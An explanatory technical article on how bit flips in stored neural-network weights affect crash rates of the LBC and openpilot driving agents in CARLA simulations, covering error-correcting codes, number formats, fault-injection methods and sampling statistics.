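# Hardware faults in camera-based driving agents: how corrupted weights change crash rates in simulation

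## What is a camera-based driving agent, and how does a hardware fault reach its weights?

A camera-based driving agent is software that maps images of the road and a few other inputs, such as the vehicle's speed, to a planned path or to steering, throttle and brake commands. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose constants, called weights, are set during training. The weights then stay fixed in the memory of the vehicle's computer, and the network uses them to process every image. A hardware fault can change a weight without stopping the program, so the car keeps driving with a network that differs from the one its developers tested.

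Researchers study the effects of these faults through fault injection, in which they corrupt weights on purpose and let the damaged network drive a simulated car. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Schmedding, Schowitz et al., 2024) tests two agents, the research system Learning by Cheating (LBC) and openpilot, a driver-assistance product from comma.ai. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tests only openpilot and searches for where and when a fault does the most harm. The effect of a wrong weight on the car depends on every step between the camera and the brakes, and these steps differ greatly between LBC and openpilot.

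### One image through Learning by Cheating

In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) built LBC, an agent that drives through simulated towns with one forward-facing camera. They first trained an agent that "cheats" by using a map of the true road layout, the traffic lights and all nearby vehicles and pedestrians. This agent then taught a second one to drive from only the camera image and the speed. Fault-injection studies corrupt the second agent.

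At each time step the agent receives a colour image of 384 by 160 pixels, the current speed, and one of four commands from a route planner: follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight. The image passes through ResNet-34, a widely used image-recognition network that consists mostly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position. The results, called activations, are the input of the next layer. ResNet-34 shrinks the image grid, and three more layers then enlarge it and take in the speed. The network then splits into four branches, one for each command, and only the branch that matches the current command steers the car.

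The branch does not produce a steering angle. It produces five heat maps, grids of 96 by 40 cells with high values where the car should be at successive moments in the near future. A step called soft-argmax then reduces each heat map *h* to a single point by averaging the positions of all cells, with the heat values as weights of the average:

*waypoint* = Σ (x, y) · h(x, y) / Σ h(x, y)

This gives five waypoints in the camera image, and a fixed geometric formula projects them onto the road. An average of cell positions always lies inside the grid, as long as the heat values are finite and not negative. A badly damaged network can therefore still output five points in the form of a path, and nothing in their form would obviously cause a later step to reject them.

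The rest of LBC is ordinary code without learned weights. Two PID controllers (the standard kind of feedback controller, which responds to the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change) turn the waypoints into commands. The first sets the throttle to reach the average speed the car needs to pass through all the waypoints, and brakes only if this target speed is below 2 km/h. The second fits a circular arc to the waypoints and steers towards a point on it, which is near the second waypoint on a straight course, the third in a right turn and the fourth in a left turn. Chen and colleagues used an arc because it averages out the error of any single waypoint. However, a fault early in the network can displace all five waypoints together, so that the arc is fitted to five wrong points.

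LBC has no separate obstacle detector and, as Schmedding and colleagues note, no alerts or safety checks. The car stops if the waypoints bunch up close to it and otherwise keeps going.

### openpilot and the person behind the wheel

openpilot runs on real roads. comma.ai's compatibility list, *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles*, dates from February 2026. The product combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, with automatic lane centring. In the versions that the fault-injection studies used, both functions depend on a network called Supercombo.

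Supercombo takes two camera images and three other inputs: whether traffic drives on the left or the right, an intended manoeuvre such as a lane change, and a "recurrent state", which is a set of values the network carries over from its previous pass. An EfficientNet-B2 convolutional network processes the images. Separate branches then compute fifteen groups of outputs, including lane lines, road edges, the position of the vehicle ahead and the probability that there is one, the car's own motion, and a plan, which is the path to drive. Each pass produces 6,472 output numbers (*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, 2023), compared with ten for LBC's five waypoints.

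Conventional code again turns the network's prediction into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) describes how openpilot feeds the predicted trajectory to PID controllers and a model predictive controller, which looks for the best series of control actions over a short stretch of future driving. This more elaborate process gives openpilot some checks that LBC lacks. For instance, if the predictive controller finds no feasible solution for the path it receives, openpilot raises an alert and returns control to the driver. Supercombo also uses all its layers for every image, whereas a fault in LBC's left-turn branch has no effect until the car has to turn left.

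The larger difference between openpilot and LBC is whether a human supervises the driving. SAE International, the engineering society whose scale the industry uses, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but a human must supervise it continuously and be ready to step in at any moment. At Level 4, the system drives without supervision within the conditions it was designed for. openpilot is a Level 2 system. Schmedding and colleagues class LBC as Level 4 because no human takes part in the driving. This classification describes LBC's design and does not mean it is fit for real traffic. Chen and colleagues trained and tested it entirely in simulation.

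comma.ai is plain about what it expects of the driver. Its documentation on *Safety* requires the driver to be alert at all times and adds that alertness is "necessary, but not sufficient"; the one on *Limitations* warns that unexpected steering may occur. The design tries to leave the driver time for a correction. According to *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), openpilot restricts its steering so that about one second passes before the car departs significantly from its path, for example by crossing a lane line, and the driver can overpower it with less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque on the wheel. In an older blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai went so far as to claim that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, because separate code on the interface to the car limits the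 commands and because "doing nothing is always a safe option" at Level 2.

That claim holds only if the driver is paying attention, because a corrupted network can still issue wrong commands within the permitted limits, and a person has to notice them. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that an automated drive can go from normal to a fatal crash within seconds, while a supervisor whose attention has drifted can take tens of seconds to grasp the situation again. This is why some systems, including openpilot, use cameras to monitor the driver.

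Supercombo is an old network. According to comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026), lane lines and road edges are now used only for display, and a small transformer (a newer type of network), trained in a simulator that is itself a neural network, does the driving. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a recent openpilot model called Cinque and reports that it has 352.9 million weights in the image encoder, 16.2 million in the planning part and 12.5 million for auxiliary outputs. Together, that is roughly 66 times the size of the Supercombo that Schmedding and colleagues corrupted. Cinque is still a Level 2 model and cannot turn at intersections. A crash rate from the old network can't simply be applied to the new one, though the new one also depends on weights in memory.

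### The simulated road

Both agents drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. CARLA includes towns with streets, buildings, traffic signs, vehicles and pedestrians, and lets the experimenter set the weather and time of day. It renders what a camera on the simulated car would record and logs the car's position, speed, collisions and traffic violations.

*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli, 2022) includes the main loop that runs LBC in CARLA. At each step, the program collects an image and the car's speed, computes steering, throttle and brake, and applies them to the car. CARLA then moves the world forward and renders the next image from the car's new position. If a corrupted weight pulls the car half a metre to the left, the next image shows the road from half a metre further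 left. The network may recover, or it may drive worse because its training included few views like the new one.

### How a passing disturbance becomes a lasting error

Schmedding and colleagues count 21,268,928 weights in LBC and 5,811,616 in Supercombo. At 32 bits per weight, that is about 681 million and 186 million bits, or 85 and 23 megabytes. These bits are normally stored in DRAM, the computer's main memory, which represents each bit by a tiny electric charge. A particle from cosmic radiation or a supply voltage that is too low can disturb the charge. A change from a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse, is called a bit flip. If the disturbance doesn't damage the chip, the error is called a soft error.

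The same flip does far more harm in a weight than in most other data because the error lasts longer. A camera image lasts only until the next one replaces it. The network recomputes its activations for each frame, so an error in one usually disappears within a fraction of a second (Supercombo's recurrent state is an exception, since it passes values on to the next frame). The program never rewrites a weight while the car is driving. DRAM refreshes its cells many times a second, but this only renews the value each cell already holds, even if that value is wrong. Zhao and colleagues base their fault model on this persistence, with a transient disturbance corrupting a parameter that the network then uses for every later frame. The error lasts until the software reloads the weights from an intact copy in storage, typically at a restart.

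Chen and colleagues recorded their training drives at 10 frames per second. At that rate, the network runs 600 times a minute and uses a corrupted weight in every pass. Within each pass, a convolutional layer applies the weight at every position of its grid. The first layer of ResNet-34 halves the width and height of the image, which for LBC leaves 192 × 80 = 15,360 positions, and the wrong value enters the sum at nearly all of them.

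A bit flip in a weight doesn't have to stop the program, because the corrupted weight is still a number and the processor multiplies by it as usual. The program appears to run normally but its output is wrong, which engineers call silent data corruption. A flip in the program's instructions or in a memory address is easier to notice because it often crashes the software.

Soft errors are one of several causes of silent data corruption. Chips can also leave the factory with a defect or develop one as they age, and restarting the system does not remove it. A memory cell that always reads as 1 can corrupt whichever weight the software stores there, and a faulty arithmetic unit can produce wrong results from correct weights. In February 2026, Infobae carried a Europa Press report on research at the University of Athens. It said that Meta, Google and Alibaba had found about one in a thousand of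 their processors capable of silent faults, although manufacturers catch 95 to 99 percent of such errors in quality control. That figure is for data-centre processors and is not an estimate for the memory of a car.

A third cause is deliberate corruption of weights in memory, which Zhao and colleagues include in their fault model alongside radiation and low voltage. The physical change is the same, a few wrong bits, but an attacker would pick the bits that do the most damage, while a particle can strike anywhere and mostly hits weights of little importance. The crash rate under random faults therefore doesn't indicate the risk from an attack.

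### One, two and three wrong bits

The usual protection for memory is an error-correcting code (ECC). The memory stores a few check bits with each block of data, called a word, and the hardware uses them to detect errors when it reads the word back. The common type corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two. A typical word has 64 data bits, enough for two 32-bit weights, and 8 check bits.

A smaller version with seven numbered bits shows how this works. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; check 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7; and check 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. In an uncorrupted word, each check covers an even number of ones. If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks, 2 + 4 = 6, gives the position of the error. The hardware then flips bit 6 back, and the program is unaffected.

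An eighth bit makes the number of ones in the whole word even, which lets the hardware distinguish one flipped bit from two. If bits 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, just as they would if only bit 5 had flipped. But a single flip would make the number of ones odd, and after two flips it is still even. The hardware therefore reports an uncorrectable error, because the checks can't identify which two bits flipped.

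The method is unreliable when three bits are wrong. If bits 3, 6 and 7 flip, the total is odd, as after a single error, and only check 2 fails, so the hardware "repairs" bit 2 and passes on a word with four wrong bits. Schmedding and colleagues class triple flips as undetectable. This is slightly too strong for the longer words of real memory, where some triple errors produce a pattern that matches no single position and the hardware reports them. Many others pass as successful corrections.

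Schmedding and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both work mainly with two bit flips at a time, reasoning that ordinary ECC cannot repair them. Schmedding and colleagues put both flips into one weight, and therefore into one memory word. Zhao and colleagues choose their two bits from many weights, so the flips can land in different words, where ECC would correct each as a single error. ECC cannot repair two flips in the same word, but it does detect them. On a computer with working ECC, such a double flip raises an error, and a vehicle that responds by reloading the weights or coming to a safe stop does not keep driving with the wrong value. The crash rates from the double-flip experiments therefore apply to a computer without ECC, or one whose software continues despite the error. ECC in memory also does not protect against errors that arise later in the arithmetic units.

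### What one flip does to one weight

How far a flip changes a weight depends on the bit and on the number format. Schmedding and colleagues corrupted weights in the 32-bit floating-point format, which works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, 8 bits hold an exponent *e*, and 23 bits hold a fraction *f*:

value = ± (1 + f) × 2^(e − 127)

Take a weight of 0.05, an unremarkable size for a trained network. It equals 1.6 × 2^−5, so the fraction is 0.6 and the stored exponent is 122, in binary 01111010. Flipping one bit at a time gives these values by direct calculation:

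| Bit that flips | The weight 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit (worth 128) | about 1.7 × 10^37 |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | about 2.7 × 10^−21, in effect zero |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.8 |
| Sign bit | −0.05 |
| Top fraction bit | about 0.034 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.05, with an error of about 4 × 10^−9 |

Flips in most of the 32 positions do little or no harm. Twenty-three of the positions belong to the fraction, where the worst flip takes away a third of this weight. A flip in the top exponent bit is far more harmful. This bit is 0 in practically every weight between −1 and 1, so flipping it multiplies the weight by 2^128. Any activation that the network computes with such a weight is far larger than all the other terms in its sum, and after another multiplication or two the result may exceed the largest number that the format can hold. Later layers sometimes remove the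 error, since many networks set negative activations to zero, however large they are. When Schmedding and colleagues tested bit positions in LBC, single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards. Zhao and colleagues add that Supercombo's last layers offer little protection, because they compute distances and speeds as plain weighted sums, which pass distortions on.

The same flip of the top exponent bit causes a smaller jump in the standard 16-bit floating-point format, which has only 5 exponent bits. It turns 0.05 into about 3,280, which is still roughly 65,000 times too large. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has a shorter fraction but keeps all 8 exponent bits, so a weight can jump to about 10^37, as it can in the 32-bit format.

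Many deployed networks store weights as 8-bit integers instead. Each stored value is a whole number from −128 to 127, and a scale factor shared by many weights converts it to the actual weight. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, one step is worth 0.5/127, or about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.05 is stored as 13. The worst single flip changes the top bit and turns 13 into −115, which represents a weight of about −0.45. The new weight is nine times as large as the original and has the wrong sign, but it is still within the range of the layer's uncorrupted weights. An integer has no exponent, so flipping a single bit can't multiply it by a huge factor. The scale factor is usually a floating-point number, so a flip in its exponent still can, but a layer has far fewer scale factors than weights.

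## How do researchers inject faults and measure crash rates?

The crash rate in a fault-injection study is the share of faulted runs that end in a collision. It depends on which faults the researchers choose, when the fault begins and how many runs they make, so crash rates from different studies can rarely be compared directly.

### Early fault injectors

*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), presented at a workshop in 2018, was one of the first tools for injecting faults into a whole driving agent. It was connected to CARLA and to a neural network that had learned to drive by imitation, using one forward-facing camera. AVFI could distort sensor data, corrupt bits in hardware components, delay or drop the network's commands, and add noise to the network's weights. It measured the share of missions the car completed in time, traffic violations per kilometre, accidents per kilometre,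 and the time between an injection and the resulting violation. A longer time gives the system more chance to notice and correct the fault. The preliminary results cover only sensor faults and delays, not weight corruption.

Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) described a more detailed injector, *Kayotee*, and tested it on Nvidia's own driving software. They followed each fault from a wrong bit in the processor to a wrong value in the software, then to a wrong driving command and finally to a dangerous position on the road. If all monitored values stayed within their normal range, they classed the fault as masked. Kayotee flips bits in the results of processor instructions but not in memory, because its developers assumed that ECC protects memory. The paper gives no numerical results, for proprietary reasons. Schmedding and colleagues later studied faults in the weights stored in memory.

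### One run, step by step

The experimenter first chooses a fault model, which is a rule for what the fault changes, and then a fault site. Experimenters commonly put the fault into the network in one of two ways.

Schmedding and colleagues corrupt the weight file before the drive. For LBC, they load the network with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, change one weight and save the result as a new file. openpilot's network comes in a different format, ONNX, so they read the file as raw bytes, search for the layer's name and flip the chosen bits of the target weight. The driving software then loads the corrupted file without needing any changes. However, the fault is present from the first image, whereas a particle can strike at any point in a journey.

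Researchers can instead alter the value while the network is running. Piazzesi and colleagues did this in LBC with PyTorchFI, an open-source tool that attaches a function, called a hook, to each layer. When the layer runs, the hook overwrites the value at the chosen position. This method can also corrupt activations, which are not stored in any file. Piazzesi and colleagues injected faults at every simulation step, and only in the ResNet-34 part of the network. Their published code calls a function that picks a random position. If it picks a new position for each image, the fault moves around the network, unlike a flipped bit in memory, which stays in one place.

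Zhao and colleagues start each run with the intact network and switch to the corrupted one during the drive. In their baseline with random timing, the switch comes between 20 and 40 seconds into a 60-second run, when the car is moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead.

The drive should be the same in every run. Schmedding and colleagues use the same map, starting position, destination, initial speed, weather and random seed for all fault sites. The seed is the number that determines the simulator's "random" choices. Their main scenario is a curved road in cloudy weather, which gives good visibility without glare. Zhao and colleagues use four scenarios: a curve, a slowdown at an intersection, a full stop for an obstacle, and another vehicle cutting in. Each starts with the car at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle.

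CARLA records lane crossings and collisions from the true positions of objects in the simulation, so it logs a collision even when the network fails to detect the other vehicle. The experimenter then compares the log with logs from golden runs, which use the same set-up without a fault.

A single golden (fault-free) run is not enough, because several programs exchange data during the drive and small timing differences change the result even with a fixed seed. Kayotee's developers added a module to synchronise the programs but still had to compare each faulty run with the range of values from many golden runs. Zhao and colleagues repeat each combination of scenario and fault type 20 times for the same reason.

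Golden runs also show how well the agent drives without faults. Piazzesi and colleagues made 120 of them on busy town routes, and 19 ended in a collision. On the hardest route, 13 of 30 did, so a collision after an injection on such a route may not be caused by the fault. They made only five runs for each injected configuration. Even if none of the five ended in a collision, the true crash rate could be as high as 45 percent (own arithmetic, at 95 percent confidence). Their tables also label the injected routes as versions 3 and 4 of each town and the golden routes as versions 1 and 2, so a direct comparison is doubtful. The study demonstrates that the method works, but its crash rates are too imprecise to rely on.

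### What counts as a hazard and what counts as a crash

Schmedding and colleagues define two hazards and two kinds of accident, and Zhao and colleagues use the same labels:

- **H1:** the car follows the vehicle ahead too closely while driving faster than it.
- **H2:** the car leaves its lane by more than a set distance, for example 0.1 metres, while above a set speed.
- **A1:** the car hits the vehicle ahead.
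- **A2:** the car hits a roadside object or a vehicle in the neighbouring lane.

The test for H1 calculates the headway in seconds by dividing the distance to the vehicle ahead by the car's own speed. Zhao and colleagues mention 2.5 seconds as a possible limit, which is 39 metres at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second). Their runs begin at 50 metres, or 3.2 seconds, so the car starts only 11 metres outside the danger zone.

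Crossing a lane line is not a hazard in itself, since the car may barely touch it. openpilot crossed a line in 10 percent of Schmedding and colleagues' golden runs without causing a hazard. Researchers choose the limits that define a hazard, so hazard rates from two studies can differ because of the limits alone. Kayotee's developers use different limits, counting a shift of more than 0.5 metres from the lane centre as a breach, along with any moment when the car needs more distance to stop than it has. Collisions can be counted without such limits, but their likelihood still depends on what there is to hit.

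LBC's test road had no vehicle ahead, so H1 and A1 could not occur, and its crash rate counts only A2. openpilot's crash rate is the sum of A1 and A2, because the first accident ends the run. Hazards can overlap, so H1 and H2 together can exceed 100 percent. Driver intervention is a possible outcome only for openpilot. Schmedding and colleagues treat an early handover to the driver as a successful defence, which leaves open whether a real driver would react in time.

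### Which fault models resemble a physical fault?

A realistic fault model should flip one bit or a few bits and leave the wrong value in place, as a soft error in memory does.

Replacing a weight with an arbitrary number does not reproduce a hardware fault. Piazzesi and colleagues drew replacement values from ranges as wide as −10,000 to 10,000, and described them as the effect of software faults. One or two bit flips can turn a 32-bit weight of 0.05 into a number no larger than about 2 or, if the top exponent bit flips, into one above 10^17, but into nothing in between (own arithmetic). Such a fault could therefore never produce a replacement value of 5,000. Adding noise to the weights, one of AVFI's options, has a similar problem, because noise usually shifts a value slightly, while a flip in the exponent multiplies or divides it.

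Another fault model sets a bit error rate, the probability that each stored bit flips independently. At a rate of one in a million, LBC would have about 681 wrong bits at once, about 21 of them top exponent bits. This might describe memory that runs at too low a voltage, where many weak cells fail together. It is a poor model of a single particle strike, since flipping two bits in LBC corresponds to a rate of only about three in a billion.

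Schmedding and colleagues flip one, two or three bits in a single weight and leave them flipped, which is the fault model closest to a particle strike. They flip two bits in most of their experiments because ordinary ECC can't correct double flips, and they cite a field study of memory faults in support.

"Random" also means different things in the two central studies. Schmedding and colleagues pick a weight at random and flip two of its bits. For their random baseline, Zhao and colleagues pick two positions anywhere in the network but flip only sign bits, which reverses a weight's sign without making it larger. This damage is mild, and the resulting crash rate is weak evidence about the effect of flips in the exponent.

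Some hardware faults corrupt many values in a pattern. Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, injected five patterns into the weights of a network that detects vehicles, lane lines and drivable road. Corrupting a whole row, or an irregular cluster named "shattered glass", did considerably more harm than corrupting a single point. Munir mostly used random noise rather than bit flips, and scored the network's outputs on video without using them to drive, so the thesis gives no crash rates. The results suggest that studies of isolated bit flips may underestimate the harm from faults that corrupt many values.

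Software injection can't show which fault patterns occur in real hardware. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) note in *TreeFI* that real faults may affect several bits or be correlated in time and space, and that modelling such faults requires detailed knowledge of the hardware. The most realistic test is to irradiate the actual device, which requires a special facility and is expensive to repeat. Simulating the chip's circuits is less realistic and still slow. Software injection is the least accurate of these methods, but it works on any computer, even before the final chip exists, and is fast enough for thousands of simulated drives.

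### How many possible faults are there?

Every stored bit of a weight is one single-bit fault site, which gives LBC 680,605,696 of them. For double and triple flips, the numbers in Schmedding and colleagues' table are too high:

| Flips in one weight | Sites per weight | LBC | Supercombo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 32 | 681 million | 186 million |
| Two, as published | 992 | 21.1 billion | 5.8 billion |
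| Two, corrected (own arithmetic) | 496 | 10.5 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Three, as published | 29,760 | 633 billion | 173 billion |
| Three, corrected (own arithmetic) | 4,960 | 105 billion | 28.8 billion |

The published double-bit figure is 32 choices for the first bit times 31 for the second. This counts every pair twice, since flipping bit 5 then bit 9 gives the same weight as flipping bit 9 then bit 5. Three bits can be flipped in six orders, so the triple-bit figure is six times too high.

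Zhao and colleagues cite the same study for "over 53 billion" double-bit locations in a production driver-assistance system, but that number is not in the table, which lists 5.8 billion for Supercombo. If the two flips can be in different weights, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Supercombo has about 17 million billion pairs of bits (own arithmetic).

None of these corrections makes an exhaustive test feasible. Testing all 2.9 billion double-bit sites of Supercombo would take about 5,500 years if each drive took one minute and drives ran one at a time. Exhaustive tests are possible only for small networks that don't drive. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) forced every bit of every weight in an image classifier to 0 and then to 1. The classifier has 268,346 weights, about one eightieth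 as many as LBC. Testing the resulting 17.2 million faults took about 37 days, or roughly a fifth of a second per fault.

### What can 1,000 random faults show?

Researchers therefore test a random sample, as pollsters do. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, worked out how many faults an experiment on a circuit needs for a given precision, and studies of neural networks have adopted their formula:

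n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

Here *N* is the number of possible faults, *n* the number to inject, *e* the acceptable error and *p* the expected share of harmful faults. The constant *t* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, meaning that the measured rate would fall within *e* of the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. The safest choice for *p* is 0.5, because it requires the largest sample. With an error of 3 percentage points, the formula gives 1,067 faults. Schmedding and colleagues inject 1,000 random faults, so their error is at most 3.1 points, which they round to 3.

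The number of faults researchers need to inject depends on the precision they want and hardly at all on the size of the network. For a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 99 percent confidence, Ruospo and colleagues needed 16,625 of the 17.2 million possible faults in their small classifier, and 16,639 of the 141 million in a larger network. At 95 percent confidence, the same margin requires about 9,600 drives for any large network.

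The margin of error is largest, at 3 points, when about half the faults cause a crash. At a crash rate of 6 percent, it is about 1.5 points. A symmetrical margin makes no sense for very low rates. For example, one crash in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate between 0.003 and 0.56 percent.

If 1,000 runs produce no crashes, a true crash rate of up to about 0.3 percent is still plausible. At a rate of 0.3 percent, the chance of 1,000 runs without a crash would be 0.997^1000, or about 5 percent. In LBC, 0.3 percent of the double-bit sites is more than 30 million faults.

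These margins hold only for independent faults drawn at random, and only for the route and weather tested. Repeated runs with the same fault show how much the outcome varies between drives, but they add no information about other faults. The 400 runs in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment use faults that a search selected for their harm, so even more runs would not make their crash rate an estimate for random faults.

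A sample large enough for the whole network can be too small for its parts. The first layer of ResNet-34 has 9,408 weights, and 1,000 random faults in LBC would hit it 0.44 times on average. In Ruospo and colleagues' network-wide sample, the first layer would receive 27 of the 16,625 faults. They conclude that such a sample gives a valid overall rate but can't rank layers or bit positions. Ranking them requires sampling each layer and bit position separately, which raised the number of injections for the small classifier to 4.9 million. That number fell to about 208,000 when they used the distribution of the weights to predict which bits matter least.

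Bires and colleagues also group the weights by value, because the same flip can have opposite effects. Flipping the exponent bit worth 4 turns 0.05 into 0.8 and 0.8 into 0.05. They inject more faults into groups that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict. In their weight experiments, this reduced the number of injections by a factor of 11 on average. All of these tests used image classifiers, and nobody has yet shown the same reduction for crash rates in a driving simulator.

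Even efficient sampling is bad at finding rare faults. If the most dangerous faults were all in 50 of Supercombo's 5.8 million weights, 1,000 random injections would have less than a 1 percent chance of hitting any of them. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that several weeks of random injection into two industrial driving systems found no safety-critical faults, while a guided search found 561 in under four hours.

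## How often does random weight corruption cause a crash, and what decides the outcome?

Random double-bit faults in a single weight led to a crash in 5.9 percent of LBC's drives and in 0.1 percent of openpilot's. Schmedding and colleagues measured these rates by injecting 1,000 faults into each network on a curved road in cloudy weather. Neither agent had a hazard or a crash in its runs without injected faults.

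| Share of runs with this event | LBC, golden | LBC, random faults | openpilot, golden | openpilot, random faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crosses a lane line | 1% | 6% | 10% | 23.4% |
| Car follows too closely (H1) | no car ahead | no car ahead | 0% | 2.0% |
| Car leaves its lane (H2) | 0% | 5.9% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Crash (A1 or A2) | 0% | 5.9% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Control returns to the driver | no driver | no driver | 0% | 21.4% |

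### Fast crashes in LBC, handovers in openpilot

LBC's 5.9 percent crash rate corresponds to about 59 crashes. Accounting only for sampling error, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate on this road is 4.6 to 7.5 percent (own arithmetic). Hazards appeared between one and two seconds into the drive, or 10 to 20 images at 10 frames per second, and every hazard became a crash. Nothing outside the network could correct the path. *Reliable Operation of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a set of slides by Yang, Smirni and colleagues on early injections into LBC, reports that in the immediate crashes the car turned sharply and drove off the road.

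openpilot had many more disturbances and far fewer crashes. About 26 of the 1,000 runs had a hazard, usually 5 to 10 seconds into the drive, and in 20 of them the car followed the vehicle ahead too closely. One run ended in a crash. In 21.4 percent of runs openpilot returned control to the driver, typically after about 10 seconds. Because these handovers count as successes, the 0.1 percent describes openpilot together with a driver who always reacts in time. With nobody at the wheel, the crash rate on this road could have been anywhere between 0.1 and 21.5 percent (own arithmetic), depending on how many of those drives would have gone wrong.

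At least 21.4 percent of the random faults disturbed openpilot enough to cause a handover, while only about 6 percent had any recorded effect on LBC, so these results don't show that openpilot's network tolerates faults better than LBC's. Part of the difference may come from the logging, since LBC has no checks that would register a milder disturbance.

Both campaigns also seem to have skipped some layers. LBC's total of 21,268,928 weights is exactly the number of convolutional weights in ResNet-34 (21,267,648) plus 320 for each of the four command branches (own arithmetic). That leaves out the three layers that enlarge the image grid. For openpilot, *Aspis* (Schmedding, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on protecting network weights, gives the same total of 5,811,616 and describes it as the weights of the convolutional layers. The total therefore excludes the fully connected layers that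 compute Supercombo's final outputs. The random faults probably never hit these layers, although they do little to dampen an error.

### Two weaker sets of random results

Piazzesi and colleagues also corrupted LBC at random, but with arbitrary numbers instead of bit flips. When they replaced weights with random values of up to 1,000 in size, 3 of 20 runs ended in a collision, and 4 of 20 did with values of up to 10,000. Overwriting the value of a single neuron (one activation) led to 16 and 20 collisions in two sets of 20 runs.

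The weight experiments may not show any effect of the faults. Together they had 7 collisions in 40 runs, or 17.5 percent, which is higher than Schmedding and colleagues' 5.9 percent, but the study's fault-free "golden" runs reached 16 percent. The study has no matched baseline, because the golden runs used different route settings. The neuron results are much firmer, with 36 collisions in 40 runs, a far higher rate than on even the hardest golden route.

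The gap between weights and neurons probably exists because a weight acts only by multiplying its input. ResNet-34 sets every negative activation to zero, so a weight's input is often zero, and then the weight's size makes no difference. An overwritten activation sends its wrong value into the network whatever the input was.

It is also unclear what each of the 20 runs tested. The published code suggests that the fault moved to a new place with every image, but elsewhere in the paper Piazzesi and colleagues describe one persistent fault. The description of Piazzesi's public code repository covers only attacks on the camera image, so it doesn't settle the question. If the fault stayed in one place, the 20 runs tested 20 faults. If it moved with every image, each run tested hundreds of faults lasting a fraction of a second, and the car had time to recover between the harmful ones. In that case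 the result has little bearing on memory errors.

A second random baseline comes from Zhao and colleagues, who flipped two random sign bits per run in openpilot. None of these runs ended in a crash. The car left its lane in 1 percent of them, the same share as in fault-free runs, and followed too closely in 0.5 percent, compared with none of the fault-free runs. Starting the random faults at dangerous moments, such as when the car was already closing in on the vehicle ahead, did not change the hazard rates. Reversing the sign of two random weights is apparently too small a change to matter at any moment of the drive.

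### Why most faults do nothing

About 94 percent of the random faults in LBC had no recorded effect. In roughly half of all cases the reason is simply that the weight hardly changes. Flipping the k-th bit of the fraction f changes it by 2^−k, so the relative change of the weight is

2^−k / (1 + f)

which is at most one half, for the top fraction bit (k = 1) when f is zero. *RangeGuard* (2026), which proposes an error-correction scheme for network weights, derives this limit for the bfloat16 format and adds that even flipping every fraction bit changes a value by less than its own size. The same reasoning applies to 32-bit weights.

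For the example weight of 0.05, the 496 possible double flips fall into four groups (own arithmetic):

| Position of the two flipped bits | Pairs | Share | The weight 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the fraction | 253 | 51.0% | 0.032 to 0.062 |
| Sign and fraction | 23 | 4.6% | −0.034 to −0.058 |
| At least one lower exponent bit, but not the top one | 189 | 38.1% | between almost zero and 1.6 in size |
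| Top exponent bit and any other bit | 31 | 6.25% | at least 9 × 10^17 in size |

Many flips in the lower exponent bits make the weight smaller. In the stored exponent of 0.05, five of the seven lower bits are ones. Flipping any one of these five divides the weight by a factor between 4 and 2^64, and the larger factors effectively remove it from the network. Losing one weight in 21 million rarely matters. Developers routinely delete a far larger share to make a network smaller, which is called pruning. In the last part of ResNet-34, most outputs are sums of 4,608 products (own arithmetic), so one missing or moderately enlarged product changes the total very little.

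Schmedding and colleagues find that networks commonly mask faults in weights that contribute little to the accuracy of the output. When they injected faults only into the 500 weights that contribute most in LBC, the crash rate roughly doubled to 12 percent.

Even a weight that becomes enormous can be harmless. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, studied single bit flips in 19 image classifiers and called a weight vulnerable if at least one flip in it lowered the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In nearly all of these networks, only 40 to 50 percent of the weights were vulnerable, mainly because of the weights' signs. An enormous positive weight produces an enormous activation, but an enormous negative weight produces a negative one, which the common ReLU function replaces with zero. Hong and colleagues confirmed this in a small network for recognising handwritten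 digits, where replacing ReLU with a function that lets negative values through raised the share of vulnerable weights from 50 to 99 percent.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the activations of each layer, doesn't remove the spikes. In the digit network, 51 percent of weights were vulnerable with batch normalisation and dropout, another common training technique, and 50 percent were vulnerable without them. Once training ends, batch normalisation only multiplies by one constant and adds another, so a value of 10^37 remains enormous.

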